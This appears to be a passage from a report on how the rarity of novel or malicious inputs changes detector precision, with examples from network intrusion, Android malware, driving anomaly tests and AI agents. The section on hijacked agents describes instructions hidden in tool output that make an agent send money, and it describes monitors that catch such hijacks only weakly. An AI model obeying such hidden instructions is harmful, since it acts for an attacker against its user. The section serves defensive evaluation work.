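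ProSub also needs an estimate of the training share, and Wallin and colleagues normally gave it the correct value. Overestimating the share did little harm. When half the unlabelled images were novel and they set the estimate to 60%, AUROC stayed at 0.98 and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Underestimating the share lowered AUROC, so they recommend a slight overestimate.

The two shares are linked if developers collect the unlabelled data from the system in use. With π at 0.01, 100,000 collected images would include about 1,000 novel ones, or 1%, far below the 40% to 50% that worked best for ProSub. Developers could add novel images from elsewhere, but these may not belong to the classes that the system will encounter.

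## How common attacks and unknown inputs are in computer security

Security researchers' figures for the share of malicious activity range from 2 events in 100,000 on a small computer network to more than half of some software downloads. But many malicious inputs are familiar to a trained detector, so these figures don't measure the share of novel inputs. It is much harder to find out how often a detector meets a kind of attack or program that wasn't in its training data.

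For an attack detector, the detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision mean the same as before, with attacks in place of novel inputs.

### Two intrusions in 100,000 events

An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out how good such a system would have to be at a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that the site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Intrusions therefore affect 20 of the day's 1,000,000 records, or 0.002%.

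His assumptions give these results:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the system catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Precision here depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and changes little with the detection rate. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needs a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors in his comparison, which flag unusual activity, had false-alarm rates at least ten times that limit. Some systems that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to it.

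His target depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

If the system in the first row catches 70% of intrusions, its precision is 99.9% in an equal mixture but 1.4% at Axelsson's site. Its total error is lower at the site, at 0.1% instead of 15%, but that is still about 50 times the error of a system that never raises an alarm there.

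Axelsson described his probabilities as subjective and called for measurements. The share of malicious inputs also depends on what counts as one input. At the same site, if 24 users each logged in once a day and the two daily intrusions each took over one of these sessions, about 8% of sessions would be malicious.

Twenty years later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One mistake, which it calls a long-standing problem in security research, is choosing performance measures that ignore how rare attacks are or the need for few false alarms. It gives an example using artificial data in which one class is 100 times as large as the other. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the classifier's precision is too low for many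 security uses.

### Android malware at 10% and 90%

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that tests of malware classifiers should contain a realistic share of malware. They found four estimates of that share for Android apps: about 6% from a large company in the industry, about 8% from a measurement study, 6% to 10% from a Google security report, and 18.8% from the records of AndroZoo, a public collection of millions of apps. They chose 10% as a rough average, which also gave them enough malware to test each month separately.

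These estimates depend on what counts as malware. Pendlebury and colleagues labeled an app in their own dataset of 129,728 apps as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, which make up about 13% of AndroZoo. The 10% is also a share of apps, so it may differ for a phone owner who installs only popular ones.

Researchers trained two well-known malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. To raise the share of malware in the test from 10% to 90%, they removed harmless apps at random and kept all the malware. The detection rate stayed the same, but precision, and therefore the F1 score, rose.

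The table shows F1 for each classifier. The values for an equal mixture are approximate and were calculated from the other two columns, since the detection and false-alarm rates don't change with the mixture.

| Classifier | Malware in training | F1, test with 10% malware | F1, equal mixture (calculated) | F1, test with 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
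| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The share of malware in the test matters much more for classifiers trained mostly on malware, because they flag more malicious apps and more benign ones. DREBIN's scores imply that training on 90% malware raises its detection rate from roughly 45% to 91%, but also raises its false-alarm rate from roughly 1% to 24%. Even with that many false alarms, its precision is about 97% in a test with 90% malware, compared with about 30% in the realistic test.

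A developer who tested on an equal mixture would also choose the wrong version of DREBIN. The version trained on 90% malware scores higher on that mixture, by 0.85 to 0.62, but lower on the realistic test, by 0.45 to 0.58. Some published tests do use mostly malware. For example, the MaMaDroid paper reports an F1 score of up to 0.99 with 86% malware in both training and testing.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, under the same title, to 259,230 apps and test data from 2015 to 2018. They replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. For classifiers trained on 90% malware, increasing the share of malware in the test data from 10% to 90% raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.80 for DREBIN and from 0.39 to 0.84 for DeepDrebin. For classifiers trained on 10% malware, the increases were again small, from 0.47 to 0.53 for DREBIN and from 0.36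 to 0.39 for DeepDrebin.

Kan and colleagues also warn against using 10% as a universal benchmark and recommend reassessing it regularly. For Windows programs and PDF files, they say comprehensive evidence about the real share is lacking, so they kept the malware shares in two existing datasets, about 37% and 7%. They argue that the Windows share is credible because the dataset is large and its sources are varied. This argument is weak because a large and varied dataset can still contain far too much malware.

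Malicious inputs are sometimes the majority. Pendlebury and colleagues cite studies of software downloads on desktop computers in which most of the web addresses were malicious. Testing a detector for such downloads on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files would underrepresent malware.

### Hijacked and failed AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, payment services and web browsers. An attacker can hijack the agent by hiding instructions, for example to send money, in text that a tool returns. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls.

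An audit of eleven earlier evaluations found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples in test sets that also contained normal samples. None of the evaluations varied this share.

Their own main test used an almost exactly equal mixture of 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions from a synthetic collection called AgentDrift. One of their detectors was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which used the tools the agent called and features such as session length. Its AUROC was 87.9%. At a threshold chosen on the training data, it caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones.

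These rates give a precision of about 80% in the test pool. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the precision would be 7.6%. Of every 1,000 sessions, the detector would flag 203, and about 15 of those would be hijacked.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. The pool contained 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", which the detectors more easily mistook for attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of the ordinary sessions and 39% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless inputs were ordinary sessions and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Lowering the attack rate in the original pool from about 3.2% to about 1% would cause the same drop. A realistic share of attacks is therefore not enough to predict precision if the harmless inputs in a test are unrealistic.

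A neural network that uses the order of the tool calls did better, reaching an AUROC of 93.6% and a precision of 24% at a 2% attack rate. A detector based on the text of the sessions flagged no harmless sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the way the sessions were generated. The word "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and only 5% of the hijacked ones.

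They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded agent runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 9.6% with Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Claude estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the figures were 7.3% with Llama and 5.4% with Claude.

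The 2% rate is only an illustration. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions but say that the share is unknown. If the share were 0.1%, the precision of the logistic regression would be 0.4%.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a similar problem for agents that fail without any attack. They look for "silent" failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but raises no error. Their detector learns only from successful runs and flags runs that differ from them, so it works much like an out-of-distribution detector.

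In one of their tests, 144 of the 165 runs were failures, a share of 87%. Precision was between 97% and 99%, but flagging every run would already have given 87%. Naagarajan and Streif recalculated precision for lower failure rates:

| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |

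These projections are rough, because the test contained only 21 successful runs, and a false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to about two of them. The assumed failure rates may also be too low for some agents. On easier arithmetic problems, the models that Naagarajan and Streif tested failed on 15% to 71% of runs. At a 15% failure rate, the detection and false-alarm rates in the first row would give a precision of about 53%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

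### Malicious and novel inputs

A malware classifier learns from examples of both malware and harmless software. A new copy of a virus from its training data is malicious but familiar, while a harmless app of a new kind is novel. The two distinctions give four cases:

| | Familiar to the detector | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | malware from a known family | malware from a new family |
| **Harmless** | an ordinary app or normal traffic | a new kind of app, or traffic after a network change |

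The share of malicious inputs comes from the top row and π from the right-hand column, so neither share determines the other.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 apps are malicious, and that 20% of the malicious apps and 5% of the harmless ones are of new kinds. Then 200 malicious apps and 450 harmless ones are novel, so π is 6.5%, while the malware share is 10%. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly these 650 apps. Used as a malware detector, it would have a precision of 31% and would miss 800 of the 1,000 malicious apps. The same problem arises in any test that treats unusual inputs as malicious.

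For a detector trained only on normal activity, every attack comes from outside the training data, so Axelsson's share of 0.002% is closer to π, but it still leaves out harmless novel inputs. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* that ordinary changes, such as reconfiguring a system, can also produce anomalies. They give the resulting false alarms as one reason why organisations seldom use anomaly-based systems.

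Abbasi and colleagues measured how much harmless novelty can raise the false-alarm rate. They hid the tool names in the test sessions, so that every tool looked new to the detectors, and changed nothing else. The false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. At a 2% attack rate, the network's precision could not have exceeded 3% even if it had caught every attack. The rates rose mostly because the detectors' training data contained no unknown tools. When they randomly hid 20% of the tool names during the network's training, its false-alarm rate stayed at 7% or below.

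A test that adds new attacks but no new harmless activity can miss this problem. Axelsson describes a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks without a corresponding rise in false-alarm rates. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but kept the same kind of background traffic.

### The missing measurements

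Pendlebury and colleagues' results suggest that new kinds of app are common enough to affect malware detection. With 10% malware in both training and testing, DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 when the training and test apps came from the same years and 0.58 when the test apps were newer. MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. When the years overlap, the training data probably contains at least one member of every malware family in the test, whereas newer test apps include some families unknown to the classifier. But the comparison doesn't measure the share of apps from new families, and changes within known families or among harmless apps may explain part of the fall in F1.

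*CNS-Net* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that recognises known malware families and flags unknown ones. To show the need for it, the paper cites a security company's count of more than 317 million new malware samples a year and says that many belong to no known family. "Many" could mean 5% or 50%, and a system designed for one might do poorly at the other. Even an exact figure would be a share of malware samples, not of all the files a computer receives.

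Cruz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise individual attack types in KDDCUP'99, an old but widely used set of network connections. The test set includes attack types that are absent from the training set, but more than 95% of the test data was of known types, so π was below 5%. That figure reflects how the dataset was built and cleaned. Cruz and colleagues removed duplicate records, which cut the test set from 311,029 to 77,216 records, and they dropped from the training set any attack type with fewer than 20 examples.

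The missing figure affects which classifier to use. Cruz and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, and varied the weight of novel connections in the overall accuracy. The ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate when novel connections had no weight, but the other became more accurate when their weight reached about 7%. If the weight stands for the share of novel inputs in use, an operator would need to know whether π is above or below a few per cent.

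Cruz and colleagues consider it important for future work to measure how many unknown inputs occur in realistic environments. They expect the number to vary considerably between settings, and they note that it isn't clear whether a new form of normal behaviour should count as unknown. They didn't count it in their own test, because the dataset has a single label for all normal traffic. Counting it could make π much larger.

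### Attackers can change the share

Even an accurate measurement could soon be out of date, because attackers decide how many attacks to launch and when. Arp and colleagues warn that shifts in attackers' behaviour can change the ratio between classes over time.

Suppose someone runs an automated attack 1,000 times in one day at Axelsson's site. The share of malicious events rises from 0.002% to about 1%. For a system that catches 70% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision rises from 1.4% to about 88%, then falls back when the attack stops, although the system hasn't changed. The system is not necessarily more useful during the attack, because a report of one of the two original intrusions could easily be overlooked among 700 correct alarms about the automated attack. If the automated attack is of a new type, π rises along with the share of malicious events.

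An attacker can also increase π by sending harmless but unusual traffic. If the system flagged a tenth of 10,000 such events, it would raise 1,000 extra false alarms in a day, and its precision would fall to about 0.1%. This could help the attacker later. Axelsson repeats the old security lore that staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore a real one.

A single historical attack rate can't represent both days with few attacks and days with many. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%. For a network like Axelsson's, the range would have to start far below 1%.

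## How common unknown objects are in driving

Unknown objects fill 14% of the pixels in one popular driving test, but they appear in only about 0.1% of the images in a large collection of ordinary recordings. The figures differ partly because the images were chosen differently and partly because one is a share of pixels and the other a share of images. The share of novel inputs, π, can be measured over pixels, objects, frames (single images from a video) or longer stretches of driving.

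### One horse, four shares

Suppose a car drives for an hour with a camera that takes 10 frames a second. It passes 1,999 familiar road users and one horse. The horse is in view for 5 seconds and fills 0.5% of the image on average.

| What counts as one input | Novel | Total | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-second stretch of driving | 1 | 360 | 0.28% |
| A frame | 50 | 36,000 | 0.14% |
| An object | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
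| A pixel | 0.5% of the pixels in 50 frames | all pixels in 36,000 frames | 0.0007% |

The highest of these shares is 400 times the lowest, although all four describe the same hour. The encounter with the horse can also be expressed as a rate of one per hour, or one per 50 km at 50 km/h. That rate can't be used in the formula for precision until someone decides what counts as a familiar encounter.

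If a researcher kept only the 50 frames that show the horse, π would rise to 100% by frame but only to 0.5% by pixel. The best-known tests of novelty detection in driving resemble this case.

### Test sets with an unknown object in every frame

Most of these tests involve segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The detector gives each pixel a novelty score. The familiar classes are usually the 19 in Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes.

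In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) placed objects such as pallets on streets and filmed them from an approaching car. They labelled every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames from 112 sequences. They measured the detection and false-alarm rates by pixel, and the number of false detections per frame.

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues relabelled part of this material. They kept only the frames that contain an object, and dropped sequences in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes includes both. They report AUPR and FPR95, here the share of familiar pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones.

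*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) provides two more sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 street photographs collected from the web, each with at least one anomaly, such as an animal or an unfamiliar vehicle. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of objects placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Each photograph shows its obstacles at one distance, which implies that every image contains at least one obstacle. The paper reports AUPR, FPR95 and the number of anomalous regions that a method detects, misses or reports falsely.

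The table gives their figures for the share of novel pixels. The last column leaves out pixels that the tests ignore, such as those in ambiguous areas or beyond the road.

| Test set | Test images | Images with a novel object | Novel share of all pixels | Novel share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | all | 13.83% | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | all | 0.12% | 0.31% |
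| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | all | 0.23% (validation images) | 0.28% (validation images) |
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | not all | 0.12% | 0.78% |

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 both have a novel object in every image, but the share of scored pixels that are novel is 47 times as high in RoadAnomaly21 because its objects are much larger. Some fill 40% of the picture. Blum and colleagues also made a synthetic set by pasting animals, sofas and aeroplanes onto Cityscapes images at random sizes. Novel objects make up 2.4% of the scored pixels in that set, more than eight times the share in their real images.

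These differences make results hard to compare across sets. The best method in the first round of SegmentMeIfYouCan had an AUPR of about 85% on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, although the chance level was 14% on the first and 0.3% on the second. Its FPR95 was 15% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. At those thresholds, about 52% of the flagged pixels would be novel on RoadAnomaly21 but only 27% on RoadObstacle21, even though RoadObstacle21 has far fewer false alarms per familiar pixel.

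Scores also fall when regions are counted instead of pixels. At the threshold with the best pixel F1 score, the same method scored 77% on RoadAnomaly21 and 80% on RoadObstacle21. By region, with a required overlap of 50%, it scored 35% and 56%. It found 147 of the 262 anomalous regions in RoadAnomaly21 and reported 421 false ones, about four per image. In a pixel count, one large, correctly flagged animal can outweigh many small false patches, but it counts as only one region.

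A single region can contain several objects, such as cows standing close together. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore relabelled three of these test sets with a separate outline for each object. They also report the average number of predictions per frame, which helps identify methods that increase their chance of a match by making many predictions.

RoadAnomaly21 cannot measure false alarms on ordinary journeys. Its familiar pixels all come from pictures chosen because they show something unusual. Without ordinary frames, the false-alarm rate per frame is undefined, and a system that stopped the car at every frame would make no mistakes at that level. The same is true of RoadObstacle21 and the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues discarded the frames without objects, which is reasonable for a test of outlining objects but removes the only frames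 on which a false stop could occur.

### 90% of labelled objects, 0.1% of images

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, instead searched existing driving recordings for objects that were there by chance. They chose 1,500 images and labelled 5,937 "corner cases" in them. To qualify, an object had to be novel and either block the car's path or be about to block it. They counted an object as novel if its class was missing from a standard list of common classes, or if it was an odd example of a common class.

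More than 90% of the labelled objects belong to novel classes, an estimate that Nekrasov and colleagues repeat as "about 90%". This figure mostly follows from the rule for choosing what to label. An ordinary car in one of these images doesn't qualify as a corner case, so it isn't counted in the total, and the figure is therefore not the share of objects on the road that are novel.

Most of the images came from ONCE, a collection of about a million driving scenes recorded in Chinese cities. Li and colleagues selected 1,057 of these scenes, or roughly 0.1%. This estimates π by image for novel objects in the car's way, and it is probably the closest figure here to the share that a detector would encounter in use.

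The search has biases in both directions. Software first used a laser scanner to find objects, then removed any that an existing detector recognised as a common class. People checked only the remaining 10% or so of the scenes. If the detector had mistaken a horse for a rider, the software would have removed the horse, so the search could miss the objects that a classifier confidently misclassifies. It also left out novel objects that weren't in the car's way, such as a horse in a field.

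On the other hand, most of the corner cases are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are novel only because the list of common classes omits them. A developer who added cones and barriers to the training data could lower π considerably without any change on the roads. Cones also often stand in rows, so the choice of unit matters. The 1,057 ONCE images contain 4,413 labelled objects, about four per image, and a row of ten cones counts as ten objects but probably one encounter.

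### Scoring the road or the whole frame

Many driving tests score only the pixels on the road. In Lost and Found, the labelled road makes up about 15% of the pixels, and the test ignores nearly all the rest. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) applies the same restriction to the Fishyscapes images, because its method is designed to detect obstacles on a known road surface. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, the road label in Lost and Found is a rough four-sided shape that doesn't follow the drivable area.

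Ignoring the rest of the image raises π from 0.12% to 0.78% by reducing the number of familiar pixels. It also changes the kind of familiar pixels the detector has to handle, since tarmac is more uniform than buildings, trees and parked vehicles.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured the combined effect in July 2026. PixOOD compares small patches of an image with stored examples of each familiar class. They made it fast enough to run on a car's computer and tested two versions on Lost and Found, first on the road area and then on the whole frame. The versions use different pretrained networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, to represent the patches.

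| Version | AUPR, road only | AUPR, whole frame | FPR95, road only | FPR95, whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3 | 78.9% | 0.3% | 14.6% | 62.1% |

For the DINOv2 version, the pixel shares from Chan and colleagues let us separate the effect of a lower π from that of false alarms beyond the road. When the detector catches 95% of novel pixels on the road, its precision is about 29%. With the same false-alarm rate but the whole-frame π of 0.12%, precision would be about 6%. With the false-alarm rate measured on the whole frame, precision is 0.16%, barely above the 0.12% that a detector would get by flagging every pixel. The lower π therefore reduces precision by a factor of about 5, and the false alarms beyond the road reduce it by a further factor of roughly 40.

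Both tests use the same novel pixels, so the threshold that catches 95% of them is the same in both. If the detector flags 1.8% of road pixels and 70.5% of all familiar pixels at that threshold, it must flag about 83% of the familiar pixels outside the road.

De Martino and colleagues describe Lost and Found as fully labelled, but Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues say it has labels only for the obstacles and the road. With only those labels, scoring the whole frame counts everything else as familiar, including any unknown object beside the road. Such objects can't plausibly cover most of the image, so the detector's poor performance there is real, but 70.5% isn't an exact false-alarm rate.

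Whole-frame scores can be better than this. On railway images with digitally added obstacles, a version of the same detector trained on railway scenes reached an AUPR of 57% and an FPR95 of 30%. Those obstacles may be easier to detect than real ones because they are artificial.

De Martino and colleagues call road-only scoring optimistic because a car's camera captures the whole scene. Whether it is optimistic depends on how the car uses its detections. If the car ignores detections outside the road, the road-only score is the relevant one, provided that the car can locate the road as reliably as the test's labels mark it. The detector in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) estimates the road's outline from the network's own output and looks for gaps only inside it. Errors in the outline can cause misses or false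 alarms that don't show up in a test with labelled roads. The detector would also ignore a deer on the verge until it stepped onto the road, when the car may have little room to stop.

### Rare events in real driving

The largest published search of driving logs considered here comes from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of unusual or difficult situations. To estimate how rare these are, they ran their selection software on logs covering 6,391,012 miles. It picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, lowering the share to about 0.03%.

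The web page for Waymo's accompanying competition, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as under 0.003%, ten times lower than the paper's figure. The paper's figure is more credible because readers can check the counts behind it.

The rare cases in this dataset are mostly not novel. The dataset has 11 categories, and the three largest are intersections, foreign objects and pedestrians. A pedestrian stepping out unexpectedly is dangerous and uncommon, but pedestrians are a familiar class. The foreign-object category, which includes animals, furniture and metal debris, is the closest match for novel objects, but it also includes flooded and badly damaged roads. Some of the special vehicles, and some of the objects that Waymo's researchers found through targeted searches, may also be novel.

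The share of miles with a novel object could be higher than 0.03%. The selection rules depend on the output of Waymo's detection and tracking software, which might overlook or mislabel an unfamiliar object. The rules also select situations that affect the car, so a novel object that required no response would probably not count.

The figure is in miles, so it is hard to compare with the 0.1% of ONCE images. A car waiting at a junction records hundreds of frames without covering any distance. Converting miles into a number of scenarios requires a guess about how long each one lasts. If a typical scenario lasted 20 seconds at 30 miles per hour, it would cover a sixth of a mile. The roughly 2,070 miles that remained after review would then contain about 12,400 scenarios, or one for every 515 miles, which is about 17 hours of driving. If a scenario lasted only 5 seconds, there would be one about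 every 4 hours.

Statistics on road debris cover more relevant objects, but they count crashes rather than how often the objects appear on the road. The AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes and 72 deaths a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023. Researchers read 901 crash reports from Michigan to find how often certain types of crash involved debris, then applied the results to national data. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were involved in 29% of the debris crashes, and cargo such as sofas and mattresses in 19%. The study excluded live animals, so it would not have counted the horse.

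Most of these objects would be novel to a network trained on the Cityscapes classes. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there is one reported debris crash for every 50 to 60 million miles. Drivers must encounter debris far more often than that, because crash counts leave out anyone who sees a ladder in time and steers around it. The crash data can't show how much more often.

In the crash data, nearly half of the deaths occurred when a vehicle crashed after trying to avoid debris, usually by swerving. A false alarm that makes a car swerve could therefore do much more harm than one that makes it slow down slightly, so the relative harm of misses and false alarms depends on how the car responds.

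None of these figures gives the rate at which a car encounters objects from classes absent from its training data. The ONCE figure comes closest, but it depends heavily on whether traffic cones count as unknown objects.

### From flagged frames to alarms

At 10 frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so even a detector that flags only 1% of familiar frames will raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds on average.

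A passenger wouldn't necessarily notice 360 separate alarms, because consecutive frames look almost the same. At 50 km/h, a car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so an odd shadow that sets off the detector in one frame will probably set it off in the next few as well. If each false alarm lasts 3 seconds, or 30 frames, the 360 flagged frames make up 12 events an hour, or one every 5 minutes.

Grouping the frames changes both the false-alarm rate and π. In the hour with one horse, one of the 360 ten-second stretches contains the horse and 359 do not. If each of the 12 false events falls within a single stretch, the false-alarm rate is 12 out of 359, or 3.3% per stretch. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in a stretch of 100 frames would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The same 1% rate per frame could therefore produce 12 stretches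 with false alarms an hour or about 230, and only a test on continuous video can show which is closer.

A detector that flags 70% of frames with a horse will flag about 35 of 50 such frames. If its errors were independent, it would be practically certain to catch the horse at least once. But if the network misclassifies a horse as a motorcycle in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next. In the extreme case, the detector catches 70% of horses in every frame and misses the other 30% completely. The share of encounters in which it detects the horse can therefore be anywhere from 70% to nearly 100%, and a late detection may be useless even if it counts as a success.

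If the detector catches the horse, precision is 35 out of about 395 (9%) by frame and one in 13 (8%) by event. The two figures happen to be close because the horse and the false alarms last for similar lengths of time. If each of the roughly 360 false-alarm frames were a separate event, precision by event would be about 0.3%.

One horse an hour is also far more than a car would meet on most roads. Waymo's figure converts roughly to one rare scenario every 17 hours. At that rate, a detector with 12 false events an hour would raise about 200 false alarms for each scenario, and only some of the scenarios would involve a novel object. Even if the detector caught every scenario and each one counted as novel, it would need about 200 times fewer false events for half of its alarms to be correct.

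The published tests rarely measure anything like this. Pinggera and colleagues come closer than most, because they report false detections per frame. Their best methods covered about 40% of an average obstacle's area with three false detections per frame, which would be 108,000 an hour at 10 frames a second. But each detection is a narrow vertical box, and a single false object can produce several boxes in each of many frames, so the number of separate false alarms would be much lower. That number can't be calculated from the per-frame average.

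Repeated frames also make a test less precise than one with the same number of independent frames. In their original paper, Pinggera and colleagues list 1,068 test frames from 61 sequences, most of which show a car repeatedly approaching the same objects. For a detection rate of 70%, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points if all 1,068 frames were independent. If the detector tends to succeed or fail on a whole sequence, the effective sample size is closer to 61, and the standard error is about 6 points. They labelled every tenth frame, which avoids near-duplicates but doesn't add new encounters with objects.

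## How to build and report a test with a realistic share

A test doesn't need a realistic share of novel inputs to give realistic results. If a detector doesn't adapt, a tester can measure its detection rate D and false-alarm rate F on any convenient numbers of inputs, then calculate precision or total error for any share π. This is useful because testers seldom know π in advance, as the figures from security and driving show. Any errors in D and F will carry over into the calculated results.

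### Collect enough inputs in each group

The false-alarm rate is usually harder to measure than the detection rate, because a good detector raises few false alarms. If a detector's true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of it raising none on n familiar inputs would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So a tester who sees no alarms on 3,000 familiar inputs can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. With one alarm, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 inputs, and with two, about 6,300.

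If a test produces no false alarms, the number of harmless inputs needed to show that the false-alarm rate is below a given limit is roughly 3 divided by that limit. Axelsson's limit of 1 false alarm in 100,000 events would take 300,000 harmless events. The 45,000 familiar images in OpenOOD's ImageNet test can't establish a rate below about 1 in 15,000.

A detector with no false alarms in a small test may still be imprecise in use. The text-based detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless agent sessions, so its measured precision was 100%. They calculated that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, its precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks.

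*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) points out that 10,000 familiar inputs produce only about ten false alarms when the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Ten alarms are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. If a detector catches 70% of novel inputs and the share of novel inputs is π = 0.001, its precision could therefore be from 28% to 59%.

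Precision depends on the ratio D/F, so its error depends on the relative error in each rate. Brabec and colleagues prove that if the intervals for D and F each extend 10% of the measured value either way, the range for precision is at most 10 percentage points wide at any π. Intervals this narrow require about 165 novel inputs for a detection rate of 70% and about 380,000 familiar inputs for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These counts are for independent inputs, so a test that uses consecutive video frames needs many more.

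An equal split between novel and familiar inputs is a poor way to measure precision when false alarms are rare, although it works well for the average of the two error rates. For the example detector (D = 70%, F = 5%) and a fixed total number of test inputs, the estimated odds that a flag is correct have the smallest relative error when about 13% of the inputs are novel. If F is 0.1%, the best share is about 2%. Neither figure depends on how common novel inputs are when the detector is in use.

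A test with too many novel inputs has too few familiar ones to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. In one pool that Huang and colleagues used, 82% of the 200 time windows contained a real event, so only 36 windows could produce a false alarm. Eleven did, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 16% to 48%.

### Fix the threshold without the test data

A threshold chosen on the test inputs suits the share of novel inputs in that test, and recalculating precision for a different share doesn't correct the threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the threshold with the lowest total error is 1.00 in an equal mixture and 3.30 at π = 0.01. At π = 0.01, a threshold of 1.00 gives a precision of 5% and a threshold of 3.30 gives about 66%, though the higher threshold catches far fewer novel inputs.

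A threshold set on the test data also fits chance features of the test inputs. Abbasi and colleagues set their threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, their neural network caught only 68%. If they had set the threshold on the test data, it would have caught 80% by construction, and nobody would have seen the shortfall.

The usual solution is to choose the threshold on a third set of inputs, separate from the training and test data, but this still leaves some error. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, took 53 batches of 10,000 photographs of house numbers, set a threshold on each batch to flag 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining 520,000 or so. The rates scattered around 10% as theory predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. With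 batches of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 points.

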